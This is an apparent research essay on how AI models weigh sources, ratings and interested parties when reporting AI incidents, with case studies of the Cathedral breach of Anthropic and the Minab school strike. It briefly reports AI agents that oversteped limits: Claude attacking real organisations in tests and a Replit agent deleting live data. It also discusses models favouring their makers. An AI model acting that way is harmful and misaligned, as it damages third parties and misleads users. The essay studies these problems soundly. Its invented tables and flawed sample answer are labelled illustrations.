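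Many studies use expected calibration error instead. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A model that always said 70% would get a perfect result here, because 70% of the reports are true. But *CALIBER* (2026) warns that this kind of strategy doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot really leaked bank details needs the model to tell true reports from false ones, which the Brier score rewards.

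### What studies of calibration have found

No published study appears to have measured whether giving a model real publishers' ratings improves its calibration on news reports. The studies of the four designs measured retrieval, accuracy or changes in confidence. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* had a model assess the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and reported only that the model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

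The closest match is *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which varied the credibility of the source behind a piece of evidence and measured accuracy and calibration error. Evidence that supported the correct answer improved both. But the experiment used questions with known answers and compared types of source, such as an anonymous online post. It didn't test whether a rater's score for a particular newspaper helps.

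Calibration needs to be measured separately from accuracy. In *Look It Up* (2025), web search made models' answers more accurate, but it also made every model tested overconfident and worsened its Brier score. The effect was larger for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 than for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Source ratings could have a similar effect if a model treats claims from highly rated sources as certain. *NOVA* (2026) tries to solve a related problem, calibrating models that have retrieved unhelpful passages, but it deals with the quality of the passages rather than the reputation of their publishers.

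Models respond to a source's record when a prompt describes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) held a claim and its source fixed and varied only the percentage of earlier questions the source had supposedly answered correctly. Models followed the source more often as the percentage rose. They were especially likely to accept information that appeared to come from a lookup tool, so a rating delivered that way might get more weight than it deserves.

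Direct evidence is probably lacking because of what researchers have chosen to study. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that work on sources has mostly examined which of two conflicting documents a model selects. Researchers can test that with invented facts, but measuring calibration on real incidents requires cases where someone has established the truth.

### A test on settled incidents

A developer could fill this gap by collecting claims about AI incidents that were later settled by a court finding, a regulator's investigation, published logs or a company's admission against its own interest. The collection needs both true and false claims, and it should separate claims about what happened from claims about the cause.

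The model should see only documents from before the matter was settled, and the incidents should be more recent than its training. The rogue drone and Replit stories would be poor choices because a current model has probably already learned how they ended. For each claim, the model would state a probability in four versions of the test, with the article texts the same in each:

1. No source names, bylines or other clues to the publisher.
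2. Source names only.
3. Source names with correct ratings, meaning the scores that the rater had actually published at the time.
4. Source names with the same ratings shuffled among the publishers.

The shuffled version is important because a rating might help simply by reminding the model to be careful. These invented Brier scores show how to read the results:

| No names | Names only | Correct ratings | Shuffled ratings | Likely explanation |
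|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 | The ratings contain useful information |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Seeing any rating makes the model more careful |
| 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 | The model already knew the publishers' reputations, and wrong ratings do harm |

A model may notice that something is wrong if the version with shuffled ratings gives Reuters a score of 12. A version with ratings but no source names would show how the model uses the ratings when it can't compare them with what it remembers about the sources. Sources without a rating should stay in the test, marked as unrated, because real searches will return many of them. Since raters disagree, the test is also worth repeating with a second rater's scores.

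The wording of the ratings matters too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tells models that independent checks found a source's earlier reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A NewsGuard score isn't an accuracy rate, so a prompt that uses one should name the rater and explain the scale.

The test would need a fairly large number of incidents. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.15 across incidents, 100 incidents would give a standard error of 0.015, and the test could easily miss an improvement of 0.02. Several claims about the same incident don't count separately, because they usually depend on the same documents.

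The developer should also test whether telling the model which articles share an origin improves the Brier score more than the ratings do. If it does, tracing reports to their origins would be a better use of the developer's time than buying scores.

Finally, the average score could improve while results for some sources get worse, so the developer should separately score the claims that an unrated source reported first. For example, correct ratings might improve the overall score from 0.19 to 0.17 but worsen the score for those claims from 0.20 to 0.26. The system would then be worse at recognising a new incident from a customer's post, even though it had become better at assessing stories that newspapers had already covered.

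## When the model's maker is involved in the incident

A company whose product fails usually has the best records of the failure and the most to lose from publishing them. If it also builds language models, people may ask one of them what happened. Someone who asked Claude in October 2026 whether hackers had got into Anthropic would have relied on a model that Anthropic had trained and on news stories for which Anthropic was a main source.

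A source's stake in the incident and a model's bias towards its maker are separate problems. An interested source can mislead any model, including a competitor's, and a model that favours its maker can distort a story even when it has good documents.

### Admissions, denials and critics

A source is interested if it gains or loses depending on whether people believe it. Such a source may well be telling the truth, so we should judge each statement by its likelihood ratio. In an invented example, someone alleges that a company's chatbot leaked customers' data, and the allegation has a prior probability of 30%.

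| Company's response | Chance if the leak happened | Chance if it didn't | Probability of a leak after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 20% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Declines to comment | 30% | 19.9% | 39% |
| Denies it | 50% | 80% | 21% |

A model maker's admission of a leak is very strong evidence because companies almost never confess to leaks that didn't happen. A denial is weak evidence because many companies would issue one whether or not the leak happened.

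A company's admission is strong evidence only for what it admits. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests that should have used simulated ones. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, the company found three cases in a review of 141,006 test transcripts, and two of the three organisations reportedly hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet about those two, so its statement is strong evidence that there were at least three cases. It is weaker evidence that there were only three, because Anthropic designed the search and holds the transcripts.

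Some apparent admissions also help the company. A warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking may worry regulators, but it also advertises the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions that critics often object to AI companies' ominous statements about the dangers of their own work. Fortune (2026) interviewed a commentator who was unsure how much of the danger from Mythos, an Anthropic model, was real and how much was "marketing hype". Evidence from outside the company helps in judging such warnings. Mozilla said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which suggests that the model's abilities were more than hype.

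A company also risks less by warning about future harm than by admitting a past failure. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A company has good reason to list such risks, since investors who lose money may otherwise accuse it of hiding them. The warning is not evidence that any particular safety measure has failed.

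The company is often the only source for an internal fact, such as whether an engineer had switched off a safeguard. A model should look for someone who had access to the same facts and a reason to contradict the company. If there is no such person, it should attribute the claim to the company and adjust its earlier estimate only slightly.

Critics have interests too. A security firm that finds a serious flaw gets publicity and perhaps customers, which gives it a reason both to look hard for flaws and to exaggerate them. Its claim is more credible if it publishes steps that others can repeat, or if the software's owner releases a fix.

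### What a rating leaves out

A source rating doesn't change with the publisher's stake in a story. Anthropic has a strong interest in a story about its own security and much less in one about a robotaxi, but its website would have the same score for both.

A reranking system that favours government sources could easily favour a company's own document because it is on a government website. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, is on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. But Anthropic wrote it, and its cover carries a warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The main reason to take a prospectus seriously is that investors can sue over false statements in it, which would be just as true if the company posted it on its own site.

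### What developers tell their models

In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour could cause the company. Otherwise, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or helping people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

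Claude's instructions to avoid harming Anthropic and not to favour it could conflict. An accurate account of a security breach may damage Anthropic's reputation, and a model might soften the account for that reason. The more sensible reading is that Claude should avoid harming Anthropic through its own misconduct, such as by inventing an accusation. If reporting true but embarrassing facts counted as harm, the rule against favouring Anthropic would have almost no effect in the cases where it matters most.

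The constitution's rule that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence would, if applied consistently, cover Anthropic's own press statements.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and includes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue. This rules out softening a story to protect sales, but it is less direct than an instruction to treat an allegation against OpenAI like one against a competitor.

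The Model Spec also ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers and users when they conflict, so users have to trust that OpenAI won't add a self-serving one. Grok once had an instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, which shows that this is a realistic concern at any AI company.

Published rules also don't prove that models follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. A separate score for questions about OpenAI itself would be the useful figure for incident reporting.

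A model's answer about its maker is not a statement by its maker. In its terms for schools, Anthropic requires customers to warn users not to rely on Claude's factual claims without checking them, and adds that outputs may be inconsistent with the company's views. If Claude writes that Anthropic was negligent, that is not an admission by the company, nor is Claude a second source if it writes that Anthropic handled the matter well.

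### Testing whether a model favours its maker

*DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, which some models did. *DarkBench* concludes that developers designed some models this way, but a model's replies can't establish that, since the preference could also come from its training text. Recommending a chatbot is also a different task from weighing an allegation against its maker.

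A model can favour its own writing without favouring its maker. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 tended to prefer its own summaries of news articles, and that training models to recognise their own text strengthened this kind of preference. That is a problem when a model grades other models' work, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would believe OpenAI over a critic.

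A variant of the label-swap test could measure favouritism in incident reporting. The tester writes invented reports about an AI company and gives each to the models twice, once naming Anthropic and once naming OpenAI, with the products and executives changed to match. These invented results show each model's average confidence in the allegations:

| Model | Anthropic accused | OpenAI accused | Difference |
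|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| A model from an uninvolved developer | 65% | 70% | −5 points |
| GPT | 66% | 68% | −2 points |

Claude's gap is ten points and the uninvolved model's is five, perhaps because Anthropic has a better reputation for security in the training text. The five-point difference is a better estimate of Claude's favouritism than the full ten. GPT's gap is three points smaller than the uninvolved model's, which suggests that it slightly favours OpenAI. Gemini would be a poor choice for the uninvolved model because Google competes with both companies and has invested in Anthropic.

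If a company drafted its statement with its own model, that model might prefer the statement for its writing style, which would distort the result. To rule this out, a person should rewrite the company's and the critic's statements in the same plain style before the test. The tester should also check for models that are harsher on their makers than on other companies, perhaps because their training rewarded them for appearing independent, since that would make their answers less accurate too.

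### Cathedral and Anthropic

The news site eSecurity Planet published *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) in late October. The report in the headline was a draft by Cathedral, a security startup describing its own work. *The Washington Post* had reviewed the draft and written about it on 26 October. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, both retell the *Post*'s story. They add little independent support, but the *Post*'s story relies on two witnesses with opposed interests.

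Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral's AI agents got in through business software that other companies supply to Anthropic. According to the draft, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of systems and data, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records.

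| Claim | Who asserts it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reached some sales, human resources and IT systems | Both | Both sides' agreement is enough for most purposes |
| They found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral | Timestamped logs from the agents and the affected systems |
| The researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software | Anthropic | The same logs, from the start of the test |
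| They did not reach Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights | Anthropic | An outside investigator's review of the access logs |
| Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic | The times of the alerts and of Cathedral's report |
| There is no sign that anyone else used the flaws | Anthropic | The software suppliers' logs for as long as the flaws existed |
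| Cathedral kept its access to data to a minimum | Cathedral | A list of the files it opened or copied |
| Cathedral broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it did | Anthropic | The rules, Cathedral's submission and both sides' logs |

Anthropic's confirmation deserves high confidence, though it is weaker evidence than a voluntary admission because Cathedral could already show what it had found. The claims about timing may both be true, since Cathedral could be counting from when its agents turned to the outside software and Anthropic from the first attempt.

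Anthropic's denial about the model weights is more credible than most denials, because Cathedral was in a position to contradict it. Stolen weights would have been a far bigger story than Slack messages, and the articles mention no such claim in the draft. Suppose there was initially a 5% chance that the agents had reached the weights, and a 90% chance that Cathedral would have mentioned it if they had. Cathedral's silence then lowers the probability that they reached the weights to about 0.5%. If Cathedral had only a 50% chance of mentioning it, perhaps for legal reasons, the probability is about 2.6%. This argument doesn't cover other intruders, since Cathedral wouldn't necessarily know about them.

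Whether the breach was serious is partly a matter of judgement. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company, and Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated what it meant for national security. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that many companies struggle with the risks of outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion is useful because he belongs to neither side, although Cognition, like Anthropic, sells coding agents. But he was assessing the draft, so his review is not independent evidence of how far the agents got.

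Both companies had a lot at stake. Cathedral sells security tools to businesses and the US government, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. These interests are reasons to discount each side's characterizations of the incident and to seek the logs. Yildirim also describes racist tweets linked to another founder, Marko Elez, but they are irrelevant to the question of which files the agents opened.

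Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, pointed out that nobody had named the software suppliers or the specific flaws. Naming both once the suppliers had fixed the flaws would let other customers check their own systems, and the results would be good evidence of how widespread the danger was.

A later story could be mistaken for confirmation of Cathedral's claims about the October breach. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that another firm, Alt Security, had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. *Newsweek* published the story and displays its Trust Project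 membership beside it. A system that gave the article extra weight for that membership, and matched it to Cathedral's claims because both mention Anthropic and hackers, would wrongly count it as a second source for the breach.

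## Writing the answer and showing the evidence

Once a model has worked out who said what about an incident, it has to fit the result into a few sentences, which are all that most readers will see. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. If doubts about an incident appear only in the linked sources, most people will never learn of them.

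### How often assistants get sourcing wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of this step. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, and their journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Typical sourcing problems were citations that didn't support the claim and answers with no sources. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so it accounted for more than half of the answers with significant sourcing problems.

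These figures need some caution. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't include, and the journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work. The models are also long out of date. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025.

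Questions about AI incidents are probably among the harder ones to answer. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was changing quickly, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the study. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Smaller checks suggest the problem persists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity wrote about them, so publishing a correction isn't always enough. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers a similar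 finding by Reporters Without Borders. Neither check shows whether the overall error rate has changed.

A companion to the broadcasters' study, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into types. Source ratings would have prevented only some of them:

| Error | Example | Would a rating of the outlet have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page doesn't contain the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that appeared in neither of its sources | No |
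| The page is out of date | Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, citing a BBC page from 2006 | No, because the BBC's score doesn't depend on the age of the page |
| The answer credits the wrong origin | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies | No |
| The source has an undisclosed interest | Gemini answered a question about Putin's years as president from two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy | Perhaps, if the rater covers government sites |
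| The site has weak editorial control | Gemini cited a promotional site for AI tools that also publishes AI-generated news | Probably |
| The page is satire | Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site as evidence about Elon Musk | Yes, if the rater labels satire |

### Choosing the wording

A model should state a claim plainly when people with opposed interests agree on it, when a company admits it against its own interest, or when a court or regulator has made a finding. Replit and its customer agreed that the agent had deleted live data, so the model can state this as fact. Adding "reportedly" would make a well-supported fact seem as doubtful as a rumour, and readers can't tell which hedges matter if every sentence has one.

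When a claim comes from only one source, the model should attribute it. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would have fixed this. The model should also attribute a company's account of why its product failed and any allegation in a lawsuit. Atherton and McGregor prescribe "allegedly" for lawsuit allegations.

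The attribution should name whoever made the claim, which often isn't the outlet that published it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a claim about climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In a system that uses ratings, this mistake would also attach ZDF's score to a claim ZDF never made. If the speaker has a stake in the matter, the answer should mention it. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of US vice-president JD Vance.

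The model should report a denial from anyone it describes as accused, but call a claim "disputed" only when there is real evidence on both sides. Suppose a customer publishes logs of a data leak and the company replies only that it takes security seriously. Calling the leak disputed would give that reply too much weight. When the evidence does conflict, the model should make clear who holds which view. Perplexity failed to do this when it mixed claims from opposing sides of the war in its explanation of why Ukraine couldn't join NATO.

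For some claims, the evidence is too thin to support any conclusion. This is often true of an incident's cause when nobody has published the logs. The model should still answer the parts it can and name the record that would settle the rest. It also shouldn't mistake silence for a denial. Perplexity concluded that Musk had not given a Nazi salute, according to a Georgian broadcaster, because the broadcaster's site had no information on the subject. Similarly, a model might wrongly conclude that nobody was hurt in a robotaxi crash because the first article mentions no injuries.

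Refusing to answer at all is rarely the best response. Copilot declined to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories, a doctor accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits". Such refusals have become rare. The assistants in the broadcasters' study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. They probably should have said more often that they could give only a partial answer.

A model could also attach a probability to each claim, which is useful only if the model is well calibrated. Being open about doubt can also reduce readers' trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 Americans using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Participants who saw coloured highlighting that showed how confident the system was in parts of the text trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them, whether the colours marked only the doubtful parts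 or the confident parts as well.

A company that wants people to trust its product might take this as a reason to hide doubt. But readers benefit from trusting a claim less only when the claim is doubtful. An attribution inside the sentence may avoid lowering trust in well-supported claims, because it applies to one claim and gives a reason for caution, but Li and Aral didn't test this.

### What readers do with source ratings

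The remaining choice is whether to show readers a rating. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's ratings in everyday browsing. In May and June 2020, they offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which at the time put green or red shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and 968 of them also shared their browsing data.

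After about three weeks, the shields had not detectably changed which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The estimated changes in browsing were all below 0.08 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. In the group, 80% had the extension active both at the start and in the last week, so low take-up doesn't explain the result.

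Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% of those who shared browsing data had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free extension stopped working. Perhaps these people had learned which sites to avoid. But Aslett and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it included only about a hundred people.

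Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested publishers' names without ratings. In one experiment, 562 Americans judged 24 headlines that appeared with no publisher, with the publisher's web address in small grey text, or with the publisher's logo in a large size. In another, 1,845 people saw either the address or the logo. Neither experiment found that more prominent names helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

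This is probably because publishers' names added little to what readers could already guess. In three surveys, headlines from trusted publishers mostly sounded plausible even without the name (correlations between 0.43 and 0.73). Names made a difference only when a headline's plausibility didn't match readers' trust in its publisher. In a later experiment with 2,007 people, naming a distrusted publisher made its plausible headlines less believable, and naming a trusted one made its implausible headlines more believable.

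Naming the publisher could do harm. Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained something false. They could not settle the other 21. Naming the publisher would therefore have made readers doubt more true headlines than false ones. Readers could also doubt a sound report of an AI failure because it appeared on a disreputable site.

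Ratings worked better in a study by Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*. They asked 1,627 Americans how likely they would be to share 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a source rating of one to five stars on half of the headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings from professional fact-checkers reduced willingness to share false headlines by 0.084, and ratings from ordinary people reduced it by 0.042. The fact-checkers' ratings had no significant effect on willingness to share true headlines.

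Part of the benefit didn't depend on the information in the stars. When people saw fact-checkers' stars on some headlines, the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines grew by 0.090 for headlines with stars and by 0.045 for those without. Seeing some ratings seems to have reminded them to think about accuracy. Shuffling the ratings in a test of a model would reveal this kind of effect.

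Two other studies found benefits. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (2024), 415 people used a simulated social network in which some saw a credibility score beside each account. The scores reduced belief in false claims, though they explained only about 3% of the variation in belief. Participants also had their own scores, which fell if they shared falsehoods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rating the source. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* used news as it came out and found that information about the source helped people judge whether the stories were true. Encouraging people to search online made them believe both true and false stories more.

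The studies probably disagree because they tested different things. Celadin and colleagues measured what people said they would share, while Aslett and colleagues measured what people actually read and believed. People often share without much thought, so a reminder can easily change their minds. The ratings in the sharing experiment were also unusually informative, since half of the headlines were false and the false ones came from sites known for fabrication, whereas most people seldom saw a red shield in ordinary browsing.

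Source information may help more with breaking news and unfamiliar accounts because readers have little else to go on. AI incidents often involve both. But the first witness usually has no rating, so showing ratings will probably help readers avoid hoax sites more than it helps them decide whether to believe a customer or a company.

### Scores beside a chatbot's citations

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension now works inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension puts a score next to each rated source the chatbot cites. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

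This is an example of showing a rating without weighting by it. But the extension costs $4.95 a month, and people who pay for it are probably already careful about their news. If the results from Aslett and colleagues are a guide, the people who would benefit most are the least likely to subscribe.

None of these experiments tested scores beside a chatbot's citations, but studies of the citations themselves are somewhat concerning. Li and Aral found that reference links made people trust AI answers more, and that invalid links increased trust as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

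A high score could add to this undeserved trust, because the BBC's score would look as reassuring beside the 2006 vaccine article as beside one published this morning.

For AI incidents, a few words about where the source got its information would be more useful than a reliability rating. The citation could read "company's own statement", "customer's post with screenshots" or "repeats a CNN report". The model might get these labels wrong, but readers can check them by opening the page, which they can't do with a rating. If the system also shows a rating, it should name the rater and mark sources without one as "not rated".

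### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Many people have asked whether AI was to blame, because US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That shows heavy use of AI in the war, but not that Maven picked out the school.

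Some of the coverage comes from fewer sources than it seems to. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* both credit CNN, and Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) apparently draws on the same report. Because Russian state media, an Israeli newspaper and Iranian state media have such different loyalties, a model could easily treat their agreement as strong confirmation, even though it would still have only CNN's reporting.

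The headline of Press TV's September article, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), could mislead a model in another way. It sounds like news of an official finding, but the article relies on what officials involved in the investigation said. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings in July. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, and no official findings appear to have come out by early December.

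Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

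| Claim | Origin | Denial or gap | How to word it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Unnamed US officials, against their own side's interest | No published finding | State plainly |
| About 170 people died, including about 120 children | Press TV gives 168 dead and Sputnik more than 170; Newsweek gives the number of children | The counts differ slightly | Give approximate figures |
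| US officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible | Officials involved in the investigation, as relayed by Press TV | No published finding | Attribute, and look for the original interview |
| The Pentagon delayed its intelligence review | CNN | The other reports add no second origin | Attribute to CNN |
| Outdated intelligence and ignored warnings contributed | Unnamed US officials | No published finding | Attribute to the officials |
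| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed US officials | Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault | Call it disputed |
| Claude had a part in this strike | Reports that Maven ran Claude | Amodei said he didn't know | Say the evidence is too thin |

The first claim is the least obvious choice because the US government had not published a finding. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) states the claim as fact but describes the administration as silent about the strike. Officials have little reason to blame their own forces falsely, so this seems right.

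The claims about the cause are much weaker. Even if the intelligence was out of date, AI may have made little difference, because a human planner using the same data might have chosen the same target. Establishing what the software recommended and whether anyone checked it would require Maven's logs and the planners' records.

Suppose someone asks a model whether AI caused the strike. A model that ignored sources might write:

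> Yes. The US military's AI targeting system used outdated intelligence and selected a school, killing 168 people. A Pentagon investigation has confirmed a series of preventable failures, and news organisations in several countries have confirmed that the Pentagon delayed its review.

This answer states a disputed explanation as fact and presents unnamed officials' remarks as an official finding. It also treats copies of CNN's report as confirmation. The evidence does not show that the system selected the school.

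Now suppose a system relies on outlet ratings. It accepts Newsweek and CNN, excludes Press TV and Sputnik for low scores, and has no score for Outlook India, so it leaves that out too. It might write:

> A US strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek found that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. CNN found that the Pentagon delayed its review of the intelligence.

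Using the ratings removed the misleading headline about a Pentagon finding and the false impression that many outlets had confirmed the story. But the answer presents officials' opinions as Newsweek's own discovery, and it leaves out Palantir's denial because the page that carried it had no rating. It also leaves out the adults who died. A reader would be nearly as sure that AI was to blame as with the first answer, and perhaps surer, because the sources look respectable.

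A model that traced each claim could write:

> A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing about 170 people, including about 120 children. Whether AI contributed is disputed. Unnamed US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting system US forces were using, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. As of early December, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and it is unclear whether the system selected the school.

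This answer is longer and doesn't give the yes or no that the reader wanted. It also can't show how many officials spoke to reporters or where they got their information, so "unnamed US officials" might mean two people repeating the same rumour. The date matters because the Pentagon could publish its findings at any time.

The answer also doesn't mention Claude. Another company's model could defensibly leave it out, because there is so little evidence about Claude's role. But if Claude wrote the answer, readers could reasonably suspect it of protecting Anthropic, so it should add that the system reportedly ran Claude and that Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.
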